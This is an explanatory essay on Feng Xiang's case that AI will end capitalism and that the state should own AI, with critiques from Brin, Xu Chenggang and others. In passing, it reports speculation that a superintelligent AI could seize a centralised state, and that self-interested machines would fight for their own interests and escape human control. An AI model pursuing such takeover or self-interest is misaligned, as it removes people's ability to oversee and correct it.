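# Feng Xiang's argument that artificial intelligence will end capitalism

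## Feng Xiang's legal work and his case against intellectual property, to 2018

Feng Xiang (冯象) is a professor of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In a 2018 essay for The Washington Post, he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy so many jobs that capitalism cannot survive, and that the state should therefore own AI. The essay grew out of his talk at an AI workshop in Beijing at the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, an American research institute, according to Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor* (2018).

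Feng studied literature before he turned to law. He studied English in Kunming and at Peking University, then earned a doctorate in medieval literature at Harvard and a law degree at Yale. He holds the Mei Ru'ao chair in law at Tsinghua. He has translated *Beowulf*, the Torah, the Bible's wisdom books and the New Testament into Chinese. Under the name Peter Feng, he also wrote a textbook in English, *Intellectual Property in China* (1997, second edition 2003).

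In a memoir essay, *那生还的和牺牲了的* ("Those who survived and those who were sacrificed"), Feng describes how he came to change careers. In 1988 a friend interning in the office of Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, told him how lawyers manoeuvred inside the state government. Feng wondered whether this "dirty" rule of law was a preview of China's future, and asked a lawyer he knew about applying to law school. The lawyer told him that law had always been a branch of literature, a matter of rhetoric. He also lent Feng a book from Duncan Kennedy, a leader of critical legal studies, a movement of left-wing American scholars who treat law as a form of politics.

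Feng remained suspicious of the rule of law as an ideal in his later writing. In an essay on the Fangshan district court in Beijing, he defended judges who settle disputes by mediation before trial. Chinese colleagues wanted American-style courts, but Feng answered that people will respect procedure only after the courts have given them justice.

### The economic terms

Much of Feng's vocabulary is Marxist. The means of production are what people use to produce goods and services, such as land, factories and machines. Feng includes AI systems and the intellectual property in them. Intellectual property consists of legal rights, such as patents, copyrights and trademarks, to stop others from copying or using something intangible.

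Marx saw a basic contradiction in capitalism between collective production and private ownership of the means of production. The Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai (寇宗来, 2018) applies this idea to automation in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI has arrived, can communism be far off?"). Kou writes that once machines do all large-scale production, people can do what AI cannot, work in markets too small to be worth automating, or work because they want to. The last option is Marx's communism, and Kou thinks it requires an end to the contradiction over ownership.

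In a planned economy, a central authority decides what factories make and who gets it, instead of leaving this to prices and competition. China calls its current system a socialist market economy, in which markets and private firms operate under Communist Party rule alongside a large state-owned sector.

Nationalisation also differs from regulation. A government that caps a power company's prices is regulating it, but the shareholders still own the company and keep any remaining profit. If the government takes over the shares, it nationalises the company and the profit becomes public money. Feng's proposal for AI concerns who owns it, so even strict rules for private AI companies would fall short of what he wants.

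### "The End of Intellectual Property"

Feng made his case against intellectual property in a keynote lecture in Taiwan in November 2011 and published it the following March. His argument does not involve AI. Feng (2012), *The End of Intellectual Property*, argues that the rights survive in statutes and treaties but nobody can enforce them. People infringe them every day by running a program, choosing a handbag or sharing a song, and Feng holds that Americans do this in much the same way as the Chinese. When officials in Kunming shut 22 fake Apple stores in 2011, he expected new ones to open nearby, since customers wanted them.

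His most striking evidence comes from the rights owners' side. He cites US International Trade Commission figures, taken from a news site, showing that American copyright and software companies lost $48 billion in revenue to infringement in China in 2009 and spent another $500 million dealing with it. The United States also lost 2.1 million jobs, according to the same figures. Feng distrusts such numbers because they are valid only if Chinese users could and would pay American prices. But if they are true, he argues, two decades of American pressure had failed, and more of the same was "beating a dead horse".

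He adds that a great power would have responded to losses on this scale with bombers if anything other than intellectual property had been at stake. He thought Washington could only negotiate and threaten because an all-out trade war would hurt both economies. This part of his argument was weakened when the United States began to put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, after an official investigation into China's treatment of American technology and intellectual property.

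Feng then takes up the usual explanations for weak enforcement in China. Some commentators expect protection to tighten as the country grows richer and its companies have more inventions to defend. Feng replies that the private sector already produced 70% of China's GDP, yet piracy was more widespread than ever. Others blame traditional culture. Feng answers that public ownership of brands and inventions was a socialist practice, not a traditional one, and that resistance to private ownership of ideas should have faded because China had largely "abandoned socialism to embrace capitalism". The legal scholar Randall Peerenboom listed institutional faults, from weak courts to corruption. Feng finds the list contradictory because it counts both deference to authority and the fragmentation of authority as obstacles.

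His own account starts from what the rights are for. Officially they promote the arts, science and fair competition. In practice, Feng says, borrowing a definition from the legal theorist Peter Drahos, they are "a property form that allows private hands to capture important abstract objects". He reads China's own legislation this way:

- The trademark system of 1983 replaced brands that regions and government departments had assigned, so that a market could start to function.
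- The patent system of 1985 helped to dismantle the socialist work unit. Its members became ordinary employees, and the law could now treat their research as work for hire.
- Copyright, which Feng dates to 1990, reached back to works from before the law. People who had made them under socialist ideals had to argue over them as private property.

All of this happened before China systematically codified its contract, tort and property law. In Feng's view, intellectual property law led the way back to capitalism.

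A dispute over a revolutionary ballet illustrates what Feng means by copyright reaching into the past. Su Li (苏力, 2018), in *昔日“琼花”，今日“秋菊”*, recounts how the company now known as the National Ballet of China staged *The Red Detachment of Women* in 1964, based on a film by the screenwriter Liang Xin. Once China had a copyright law, the company approached Liang, and in June 1993 it signed an agreement that his lawyer had prepared. The two sides later fell out. Su Li, a law professor at Peking University, argues that so many people create a ballet that individual rights fragment its ownership until nobody can use the whole work. He would presume that the company holds the copyright and would consider exempting it from paying the original author. This remedy is milder than Feng's because it keeps the copyright but gives it to a different owner.

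Feng argues that the new rights failed because a legal monopoly over ideas can last only where copying is slow and expensive. He remembers duplicating books by mimeograph, which took skill and patience. The internet made digital material easy to copy, and outsourcing did much the same for physical goods. American, European and Japanese companies moved production to China, partly because intellectual property cost them less there, and their engineers, managers and know-how went too. Local firms learned to make cheap and sometimes good imitations. Feng points out that many of the infringers were the foreign companies' own contractors, suppliers or subsidiaries. Because the internet and outsourcing are global, he doesn't attribute the failure to a special "China model", and he expects countries with strict enforcement to relax it to compete.

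The conclusion is less drastic than the title. Feng expects "lower" forms of intellectual property, with looser enforcement, and he asks for a new legal theory to fit them. His model is Saint Paul, who set aside circumcision and the dietary laws so that gentiles could join the new faith. Feng sees weak enforcement as a sign of a lively market economy and thinks that China's experience points to the future of global capitalism. He does not predict the end of capitalism here, but seven years later he wrote that AI would end it.

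### How much the copying proves

Feng makes a good case that infringement was widespread and that American pressure had not stopped it, but this does not show that intellectual property rights were dying. Companies can lose a great deal of revenue to infringement and still live off their paying customers, and the $48 billion in lost revenue does not measure how much the same companies continued to collect.

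Later figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse. China's copyright industries added 6.63 trillion yuan of value in 2018, or 7.37% of GDP, and grew by 9% that year, according to figures cited in Sun Yuanzhao's comments on a draft copyright law, *对《中华人民共和国著作权法》（修正案草案）的反馈意见* (孙远钊, 2020). In the United States, the core copyright industries accounted for 6.85% of GDP in 2017 and about 5.7 million jobs. These totals do not measure the value of the rights themselves, because people would write some software and make some films without copyright. But industries of that size clearly still had paying customers.

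The claim about growth is weaker still. Feng infers that loose enforcement of intellectual property gave Chinese companies an edge, because China's economy grew quickly during that time. But he doesn't compare China with countries where enforcement was just as loose and growth was slow, so the advantage could have come from something else.

He also gives little attention to the main argument for intellectual property rights. Francis Gurry (高锐, 2013) set it out in *知识产权的作用再思考* as head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for the field. Knowledge costs money to create, but once it exists anyone can use it without taking it from its maker. Exclusive rights let the maker sell access and so recover the cost. Gurry tells the story of the Irish monk Columba, who copied illuminations from a manuscript that Finnian had lent him and pleaded that the copying had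 not harmed Finnian's book. The king ruled against him, saying that the copy belongs to the book as the calf belongs to the cow. Columba's plea is close to Feng's view, but it leaves open who would pay for the next manuscript, which is a serious question for an expensive drug or machine.

Other Chinese scholars drew different conclusions from the same upheaval. Wang Taiping (王太平, 2011), in *知识产权制度的未来*, agreed that digital networks had brought intellectual property into an unprecedented crisis, but proposed a variety of incentives because no single system suits every field of knowledge. By contrast, Wu Zhipan (吴志攀) of Peking University, in *知识领土中的法律问题*, written around 2011, called China "big but not rich" because it worked at the cheap end of production and owned too little "knowledge territory". He gave the example of bottled water, an ordinary product that can earn a brand a great deal.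 If Wu is right, exclusive rights still decided who made the money, whatever was on sale in the street markets.

### *I Am Alpha*

In 2018 Feng combined his legal criticism with AI in a Chinese book, *I Am Alpha: On Law and Artificial Intelligence* (我是阿尔法). The title comes from the Book of Revelation, where God is the Alpha and the Omega, the beginning and the end. Feng likewise presents AI as both the start of a new era and the possible end of the old legal order. Prabhat Katyayan Mishra, a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University, reviewed the book while a visiting fellow at the Harvard-Yenching Institute. His review, *我是阿尔法 论法和人工智能 Ego Alpha*, describes it as a set of poetic and allegorical meditations rather than a research monograph or philosophical treatise. The book includes anecdotes from history and from Feng's life, and one chapter is a partly autobiographical tale of resilience.

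The preface contrasts the Chinese revolution's ideals of collective ownership and the public good with an imported law built on private ownership and profit. Feng argues that China's adoption of this law has conflicted with its socialist commitments. Another chapter returns to the topics of the 2011 lecture, including the internet, globalisation and disruptive innovation. Feng now calls for rules that favour open-source software and collaboration.

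He also compares intellectual property to a peacock's tail, prestigious but of little practical use, and says it stifles innovation and creates monopolies. This is hard to reconcile with the lecture, because rights that nobody can enforce cannot do much to stifle anyone. Feng could answer that large companies can enforce them against small ones, but then intellectual property can still be enforced where it matters most.

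Feng's writing on socialism raises a similar difficulty. In 2011 he wrote that China had largely given it up, but in the book he appeals to socialist commitments as something China still has to honour. Both can be true if China professes socialism but mostly doesn't practise it. In that case, anyone who wants the Chinese state to own AI has to explain why it would run AI on socialist principles.

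In his constitutional essays, Feng writes of "constitutional voids" in China's unfinished legal reforms and criticises scholars for a "colonial" habit of copying Western models. He wants a legal system that draws on China's own history. He also discusses how hard it is in China to hold the executive to account and to have courts review laws, and he calls for practical reform. Public ownership of AI would make this accountability more important, because the executive would be responsible for much more.

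In the last chapter Feng turns to machines that surpass human intelligence. He argues that people will have to stop believing they are exceptional and rethink the ethics of their dealings with machines. He sees AI as a means to universal welfare and the communist ideal of shared abundance. Machines would do the labour, the state would own and guide them, and people would be free for intellectual and creative work. The theme is still current in China. Daniel Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, finds the hope of freedom from material necessity in both the Marxist and Confucian traditions.

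Mishra admires the book's range, calls it "bold and thought-provoking" and credits Feng with connecting the history of law to present problems. But Mishra also finds the narrative fragmented, with no cohesive central argument, and sees "a naive sanguinity" in Feng's path from state ownership to freedom. The complaint about that path is fair, because a transfer of ownership determines who receives the income from the machines, but someone must still decide to share it. The warning about "data billionaires" that Mishra quotes comes from Feng's 2018 English essay, not from the book.

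In Mishra's reading, Feng objects that a handful of technology companies own the means of production, which now means intellectual property and, by extension, the AI systems of the future. The legal scholar Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2019), in *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革*, also describes information giants that use intellectual property as a legal platform to dominate the production and consumption of information across borders. These accounts differ greatly from the 2011 picture of intellectual property as a dying institution. AI also makes ownership worth more, because the owner of a system that does the work of translators or programmers can charge for that work, and not just for aRecording or text. Feng's old test, whether copying is cheap, also leads to a different result here, since a company that keeps its AI system on its own computers and sells only the output has less to fear from copying than a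 record label did.

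## The 2018 essay and its case for public ownership of AI

The Beijing workshop, held on 17 and 18 March 2018, was the first in a series on AI, robotics and society. More than 40 people from universities, research institutes and the finance sector attended, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*. Most of the talks in the institute's summary concern science or ethics. For example, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described his plans for AI modelled on the brain, and Luo Dingsheng of Peking University discussed privacy and dignity in the design of nursing robots.

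Feng's essay is about who should own AI. The WorldPost, a partnership of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post, published it in early May 2018 under the title *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*. Mishra cites a three-page reprint in *New Perspectives Quarterly* 35(3). The essay is too short for Feng to defend many of the steps in his argument.

### The steps

The argument runs as follows:

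1. AI becomes a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every part of life, as electricity has.
2. Robots take over more and more work until most people cannot find a job. Feng calls mass unemployment inevitable.
3. The owners of AI collect rents, meaning income they receive because they control something that others need. Their intellectual property gives them this control, and they become a "dictatorship of AI oligarchs".
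4. Companies answer to their shareholders and will not support the people they have put out of work. Feng imagines the robot owners saying, "We are not an employment agency or a charity."
5. The state must therefore step in. Feng accepts that a market can work "reasonably if unequally" while industry employs most people, but not once industry produces only joblessness.
6. AI can also process enough information to replace market signals, such as prices, in deciding what an economy should produce.
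7. Public ownership of AI is therefore both necessary and workable.

Feng argues that unemployment makes public ownership necessary and that computing power makes it workable. The first claim can hold without the second, because a state could own the AI companies and still let them compete and set prices, as many Chinese state-owned firms do. If computers turn out to be bad at planning, Feng's case for a planned economy fails, but much of his case for public ownership still stands.

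Feng gives no figures or dates for the loss of jobs. Michael Timothy Bennett and Sean Welsh criticize this kind of prediction in their reply, *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (Quillette, 2022). They note that Marxists have foretold the end of capitalism since 1848 and that the German magazine Der Spiegel has run covers about robots and mass unemployment since 1964. These false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they can't settle the matter, because earlier machines never threatened nearly every kind of work at once.

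Feng supports his claim about shareholders by citing the profits that Google and Apple kept in offshore havens and the scandal then surrounding Facebook's business model. He blames Western law, which he says protects private property above all else. But a legislature can close a tax loophole without taking over the company that used it, and Feng does not explain why legislatures would fail to do so even if most voters were out of work.

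### What would end capitalism

The essay's title predicts the end of capitalism outright, but the text makes it conditional. Feng warns of an oligarchy of "data billionaires" if AI remains under the control of market forces. That oligarchy would still be capitalist, since private owners would hold the means of production and collect the income. So in Feng's account, capitalism ends only when unemployment and the demand for welfare persuade people to put AI under public ownership.

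Boing Boing's summary of 10 May 2018 gave the argument a different ending, in which shareholders have all the money, the "obsolete" workers have none, and the economy collapses. Feng does not predict this collapse or argue that companies would run out of customers. He fears a future of misery, like early industrialisation with its "satanic mills". A miserable economy can last a long time, so ending it may take a political movement, which an economy that destroys itself would not need.

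Feng also rewrites Marx's slogan, "From each according to their abilities, to each according to their needs", replacing the first half with "the inability of an AI economy to provide jobs and a living wage". He drops the duty to contribute because the machines leave most people nothing to contribute, and he bases their claim to support on the shortage of work. This is a good argument for generous welfare, but welfare does not require public ownership of AI, since a capitalist state could also pay people according to their needs.

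### Regulation or nationalisation

Feng's remedy shifts between public ownership and regulation, though regulation alone would not change who owns AI. He expects unemployment to drive "socializing or nationalizing AI", then writes that regulating private companies will become necessary, then warns of a dystopia "if we don't nationalize AI". Near the end he welcomes AI, provided it is "properly regulated in this way".

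His Chinese examples make the problem worse. He acknowledges that Alibaba and Tencent are private companies, but praises them because the state monitors them and because they "do not regard themselves as above or beyond social control". If monitoring is enough to make a private company serve society, nationalisation is unnecessary. Otherwise, China has the same problem as the West, and its present system is a poor model.

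Feng could reply that regulation is a stage on the way to public ownership, and he calls the process "a step closer to a planned market economy". But he still hadn't settled on one remedy in April 2019. In a lecture in Shanghai that month, he spoke of nationalising data but also asked for government supervision and self-discipline by industry, and said that deeper state involvement in business would not help a healthy socialist market economy.

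Bennett and Welsh reject the choice between AI oligarchs and a one-party state. They argue that regulation, antitrust law and the welfare state long ago replaced the laissez-faire capitalism Feng attacks. British government spending was less than a tenth of GDP in the 19th century, they write, and is now about a third, half of which goes to health, education and welfare. This answers the claim that capitalism can lead "nowhere but" to oligarchy. However, modern welfare states draw much of their revenue from taxes on wages, and under Feng's assumptions wages would disappear.

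### Who gets the income

An invented example shows what nationalisation would and would not change. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and company owners receive 40. AI then replaces most of the workers, and wages fall to 10 while output stays at 100, so the other 90 must go to someone.

| Arrangement | Wages | Public payments to workers | Kept by private owners | Kept by the state |
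|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Private ownership, no tax | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Private ownership, tax of 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Public ownership, 50 paid out | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Public ownership, nothing paid out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Without taxes, the result is what Feng fears. But taxing the owners 50, about 56% of their income, and giving it to workers would restore everything the workers lost and leave the owners with the 40 they had before. Public ownership can do the same for workers and leave the state with 40 more to invest or share out. But if the government spends the 90 on something else, workers are left with only 10. Nationalisation is therefore one way to solve the distribution problem that job loss creates.

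Much would also depend on what the state pays for the companies, which Feng does not discuss. If it borrows the money to buy them at full market value, the yearly interest could use up most of the 90. Nationalisation takes income from the owners only to the extent that the state pays them less than their companies are worth.

If AI also raises output, sharing becomes easier. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers, those whom AI makes more productive and those whom it can replace. Because total output grows, a tax on the first group can pay for subsidies that leave both better off. The necessary tax rate starts at zero, rises as the second group's wages fall, and later declines as the first group's wages grow further above them. The model assumes that taxes do not change how much people work. It also requires many well-paid workers to tax. Feng expects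 few such workers, so the owners would have to fund the subsidies.

Another model gives Feng some support. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of scarce forms of capital, such as computing hardware. Only policies that target the ownership of this capital or the income from it would then reduce inequality. Two that would work are a basic income funded by taxes on capital and "universal basic capital", which gives every citizen a stake in productive assets. A tax on the use of AI software would be the least effective, because software is abundant and its share of income falls.

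Feng may be right that ownership matters but wrong to trace the owners' rents to intellectual property. If hardware is the bottleneck, a state could take over every AI patent and copyright and still leave most of the income in private hands.

Ownership could also go directly to citizens. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, agrees with Feng that whoever owns the robots will hold the power, but wants to widen that ownership through employee shares, pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). In the example, workers who held five-ninths of the shares would receive 50 of the 90 as dividends, without a tax.

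### Can owners block a tax?

Feng's best reply to all this is that people who receive 90% of an economy's income can spend some of it to stop a government from taxing them. He hints at this when he contrasts a state that controls the market with "digital capitalism controlling the state".

A California vote in November 2026 fits Feng's fear. Voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Voters also passed Proposition 42, which could block future taxes on income and assets (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*).

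The spending does not prove that money decided the result. Opponents argued that the tax would drive wealthy people out of California, which is a serious worry for a state, though less so for a country. The proposal also divided Democrats. The union SEIU-UHW plans to try again in 2028.

Even if money did decide it, the case doesn't lead to nationalisation. Owners who will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid a 5% tax would presumably spend far more to avoid losing their companies. Feng's reply works only for a state that owners cannot influence, and such a state could tax them instead. He would need to show that taxation leaves owners with enough wealth to regain their influence later, which is plausible, but he doesn't argue it.

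### The comparison with weapons

Feng's second argument for state ownership is about safety and does not depend on AI causing unemployment. He writes that individuals and private companies should not possess "any exclusive cutting-edge technology or core AI platforms". He likens these to nuclear and biochemical weapons, and argues that only "a strong and stable state" can protect society from them.

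Ackerman (2026) makes the same comparison in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not control while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. Like Feng, he does not separate the economic danger from the physical one.

Nuclear weapons and AI need different remedies. A government loses little when it forbids companies to own nuclear warheads, because warheads have no civilian use. It would lose much more by banning private ownership of AI, because a system that could help design a weapon might also do a company's accounts. Governments often license dangerous technology that has civilian uses. For instance, private companies run nuclear power stations under government inspection.

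Feng's word "exclusive" also leaves unclear whether the technology should be published. Publishing it for everyone to use would help if the danger is that a few owners collect rents, and Feng has long favoured open-source software. But if AI is dangerous in the way a weapon is, publishing it would increase the danger.

Feng adds that uncontrolled digital capitalism would lead to a battle between robots for market share, as disastrous as the imperialist wars of an earlier era. But states fought those wars, and if every major power nationalised its AI, governments with armies would become rivals in place of companies.

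### Who controls the state

Feng does not say who would control the state that owns AI. He writes that China's economy "aims to harness the fruits of production for the whole population". This states a goal but not what would happen if officials ignored it. The essay doesn't mention the Communist Party.

Tribuno del Pueblo, a left-wing American newspaper and sister publication of the People's Tribune, presented Feng's proposal as good news in *‘Big data’ makes enough-for-all economy possible*. The newspaper describes his goal as a socialist economy "owned by all". On the question of who will own the robots, it writes, "Better us than the oligarchs." But state ownership does not automatically give citizens the practical rights of owners. Shareholders can usually vote and receive dividends, whereas Feng promises citizens a share of the wealth but no say in how the state runs AI.

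Boing Boing was more doubtful, objecting that Feng assumes China's system will stop being corrupt, indifferent to human rights and captured by its own oligarchs once there is abundance.

The American science-fiction writer David Brin developed this objection a month later in *Central Control over AI... and everything else* (Brin, 2018). He calls Feng's essay "cogent and thoughtful" but wrong in its conclusion. He agrees that wealth is becoming too concentrated, that technological unemployment will require a new social contract, and that AI is dangerous. But he sees little difference between rule by capitalist owners and rule by a party elite, since both put a small group at the top of a hierarchy. He argues that an elite that controlled AI would be impossible to question. It would also be prone to error, because people deceive themselves, only open criticism corrects them, and ruling elites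 suppress criticism.

Brin also worries that if AI becomes smarter than its masters, it could easily take over a state that has already gathered all power in one place, because it would need to capture only the top.

Feng trusts a strong and stable state because it can stop private owners from misusing AI. Brin argues that the same strength lets the state ignore its own citizens. Feng's comparison with nuclear weapons does not answer this objection, because a government has little use for warheads against its own population but can use AI on them every day. Bennett and Welsh give the example of a state that tracks what people read and write on their phones. Stability makes this worse, because a stable government can abuse its power for longer. The comparison also doesn't favour one-party rule, since democracies have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands too.

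Brin would instead break up power among many competing groups that hold one another to account, and give all citizens shares in the means of production. He also proposes a treaty that would require owners to declare openly what they own, including algorithms. His proposals address the danger of an unaccountable state better than anything in Feng's essay, but they do less about AI as a weapon, because spreading power more widely could put dangerous systems in more hands. Bennett and Welsh, who usually prefer distributed control, make an exception for this case, writing that if a button could end the world, it would be better for fewer people to have access to it.

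## The 2019 Shanghai lecture and the dispute over planning by computer

Feng spoke about AI again on 20 April 2019, in a public lecture in Shanghai titled "Who Is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" (谁害怕人工智能). The newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报), which hosted the lecture with East China Normal University, printed the text a week later with questions from the audience. The lecture is his last known public statement on AI.

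He still expected machines to cause a wave of unemployment, and he named the use of AI in weapons as a second danger. But he spent most of the lecture on the power that technology companies gain from their users' data and from the rules they build into their products.

### Data as property

In Feng's account, the AI business works in the opposite way to intellectual property because it does not depend on charging for access. An online platform gives its service away or sells it cheaply, and its users hand over personal information in return. They start doing so when they buy a smartphone and cannot stop. The company stores the information in a database and sells it or uses it to develop new products, and privacy gradually disappears.

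The law had not settled who owns these data. Feng noted that if each person owned their own data, Facebook would need contracts with hundreds of millions of people and could not operate. But he argued that data are already property in fact, regardless of the statutes. In legal theory, he said, anything people can trade counts as property, and users trade their data countless times a day.

This conclusion is hasty, because a contract binds only the people who made it, whereas an owner can also stop strangers from using what they own. If a rival copies a company's database, a court cannot decide whether the rival must stop just by establishing that users traded their data for a free service.

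Governments collect data too, and Feng thought China did this best. He said its big cities had road cameras every 50 metres, and he credited them with a sharp fall in violent crime. He conceded that the cameras might raise privacy worries but stressed how many cases they helped to solve. So his complaint about lost privacy applies mainly to companies, and public ownership of data would not restore people's privacy.

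### Hard rules

Feng calls the rules that companies build into their products "hard rules" (硬规则). His first example is the iron railing down the middle of many Chinese roads. A traffic law works only if drivers know it and choose to obey it, but a railing keeps them in their lane regardless. It is also cheap, and the government doesn't have to teach anyone the rule or ask the public's opinion first.

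His second example is the "agree" button on a phone. The company has written the whole contract, and a user who presses "cancel" has to do without the service. Feng feared that AI was moving the entire legal system towards rules of this kind. Legislatures are supposed to respond to what the public wants, but companies write hard rules for profit, so he expected the gap between rich and poor to widen. He also imagined machines making legislation so complicated that people would need other machines to contest it.

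The two examples have less in common than Feng suggests, because a legislature can strike out a term in a contract but nobody can negotiate with a railing. Bennett and Welsh point to the European Union, which has given people rights to data privacy, to explanations and to be forgotten. The railing is also a government rule, and Feng thinks it an advantage that the government can put one up without consulting anybody. If hard rules are dangerous because the public has no say in them, they are still dangerous when the state writes them.

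### Two futures

Feng ended by describing two possible directions. In one, companies use intellectual property to build monopolies that dominate life and society. In the other, the state nationalises data (数据国有化) and becomes deeply involved in making the rules. In that sense, he said, "we may well enter a communist society".

Data nationalisation is hard to reconcile with Feng's warning in the same lecture against deeper state involvement in business. In the ideal market economy he described, the government does little more than supervise, register companies and keep order. Perhaps he saw the socialist market economy as a stage that communism would replace, but he didn't explain how a country should move from one to the other.

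It is also unclear what nationalising data would involve. Unlike a factory, data can be copied, so a state could take a copy and leave the company with the original and all its profits. To end the monopoly Feng describes, the state would have to either forbid companies to keep the data or give their competitors a copy.

### Machines that learn self-interest

A student asked Feng whether a driverless car may kill a pedestrian to save its passengers, given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human. Feng replied that Asimov's laws treat robots as slaves, and that machines more intelligent than people might not accept this. He added that people have conflicting interests and will train machines in different values. He said that self-interest is the first principle of capitalist society, and that machines that learned it would become the "rational robots"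 of economic theory and fight for their own interests, which would begin the destruction of humanity.

That gives Feng another reason to keep AI away from capitalists, provided a public owner would teach it better values. But he told another questioner that machines, once conscious, would become a new species and follow a path humans could not control. People might end up as their pets, as Elon Musk had suggested. Feng attached no condition about who owned the machines, so if he was right, public ownership would not prevent the loss of control.

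### The Soviet mathematician

To support his hopes for a planned economy, Feng said that a Soviet mathematician had proposed a mathematical model in the 1960s that explained how planning could succeed or fail, and had won the Nobel prize in economics. Feng concluded that planning had been unsuited to an age of backward technology, but that future planners might do it very well and consider every person's needs.

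He did not name the mathematician, but Leonid Kantorovich is the only Soviet citizen to win the economics prize. Kantorovich received half of the 1975 award for work on the best use of resources, according to the Nobel organisation's page *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*.

Kantorovich's work was much older than Feng thought. In an autobiographical note, Kantorovich dates it to 1938, when a plywood trust's laboratory asked him how to distribute raw materials so that its machines would produce as much as possible. He published his method in a 1939 booklet and extended it to national planning and pricing in a 1959 book. The method, now known as linear programming, finds the best plan for given resources but doesn't explain why planned economies succeed or fail.

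A small case shows how it works. A factory makes two products:

- Each unit of A needs 2 hours of labour and 1 unit of steel.
- Each unit of B needs 1 hour of labour and 2 units of steel.
- The factory has 100 hours and 80 units of steel, and each product is worth 3.

If it makes only A, it runs out of labour after 50 units, worth 150. If it makes only B, it runs out of steel after 40 units, worth 120. The best plan is to make 40 units of A and 20 of B, which uses all the labour and steel and is worth 180.

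The calculation also gives each resource a price of 1, because one more hour or one more unit of steel would raise the value of the factory's output by 1. A third product that needs one hour and one unit of steel would therefore cost 2, and would be worth making if customers valued it at more than 2. A manager can work this out without knowing the rest of the plan. In an important part of his analysis, Kantorovich showed that a planned economy can leave decisions to local managers only if it has a rational system of prices. He is therefore an awkward authority for Feng, whose 2018 essay proposed that AI could replace market signals.

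### Who supplies the numbers?

Someone has to give the computer eight numbers before it can find the plan: four for the resources used to make the products, two for the resources available and two for what the products are worth.

If B goes out of fashion and is worth only 1, the old plan yields 140, whereas 50 A and no B would yield 150. If instead the managers who make B claim to need 3 units of steel for each one, to have some to spare, the computer orders 44 A and 12 B, worth 168, and 12 units of steel sit unused. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the inputs are wrong. A national plan would need millions of such numbers, many of which change every day.

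Economists have argued about this for a century (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, things like machines have no real market prices, so planners cannot tell which use of them is best. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would do this by trial and error, changing a price whenever a surplus or shortage appeared (Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and nobody can gather it in one place.

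Large collections of data have revived the dispute in China. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who predicted in 2016 that the planned economy would grow because data might reveal the market's invisible hand. The economist Xu Chenggang (许成钢, 2018) gave the fullest reply in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("Artificial intelligence, the industrial revolution and institutions"), about a month after Feng's essay appeared.

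Xu concedes that computers could plan production and distribution if technology stood still and factories only repeated what they had made before. But people do not know whether they want a new product until they see it. The records that Alibaba and Tencent hold show what people chose in a market, and Xu argues that they lose their meaning once the market is gone. Kou adds that if everyone obeyed the plan, their behaviour would give the planners no new information.

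Both arguments work against a planner who tells people what to consume. They are weaker against Lange's kind of planning, where people spend their income as they like and only the producers follow orders, because state shops can record what sells as well as private ones can. But such a planner still lacks a good way to value machines and to judge products that nobody has made yet.

Xu's second argument is that machines cannot record some kinds of knowledge, which he calls "soft data". For example, he says winemakers pay for panels of expert tasters because no sensor can measure what a person tastes. He also thinks no machine can learn intuition. This part of his case is weaker now, because AI systems learn many skills that their human teachers cannot put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that learn experts' working habits from transcripts and from recordings of their eye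 movements.

Some people in the AI industry still side with Hayek. The AI company Thinking Machines argued in July 2026 that planning fails because useful knowledge is local, short-lived and privately held, and that more intelligence does not help. DBx (2026), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, agreed, writing that AI can replace markets no better than an abacus can. But AI, unlike an abacus, can monitor a million tills and ask a million people what they want. As machines become able to record more knowledge, Hayek's argument depends less on knowledge that nobody can pass on and more on whether people are willing to pass it on truthfully.

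Xu's argument is much stronger on this point. He blames the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of the late 1950s, partly on the failure of information to get through, which he attributes to institutions rather than technology. People who know their privacy is unprotected withhold information or give false answers. This is a serious problem for data nationalisation, because the state that collected the data would also make the rules and could punish people for what the data revealed.

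### New products and failed plans

Xu also argues that planning removes the incentive to innovate. Inventors usually have little money of their own, and nobody can know in advance what an invention will be worth. In a market, inventors can try one venture capitalist after another, and an investor who guesses wrong bears the loss, whereas a planner would have to choose for everybody.

Bennett and Welsh make a similar point using the distinction in machine learning between exploitation and exploration. A learning system can exploit what has worked so far, or explore by trying something that looks worse in case the existing data are misleading. Exploration is useful in a world that nobody understands well. When many people make their own choices, they explore constantly and can copy whatever succeeds. Markets also correct errors, because customers who dislike a product buy from someone else.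 Bennett and Welsh think that even the most intelligent possible planner would do worse than a collection of specialists who each know their own task.

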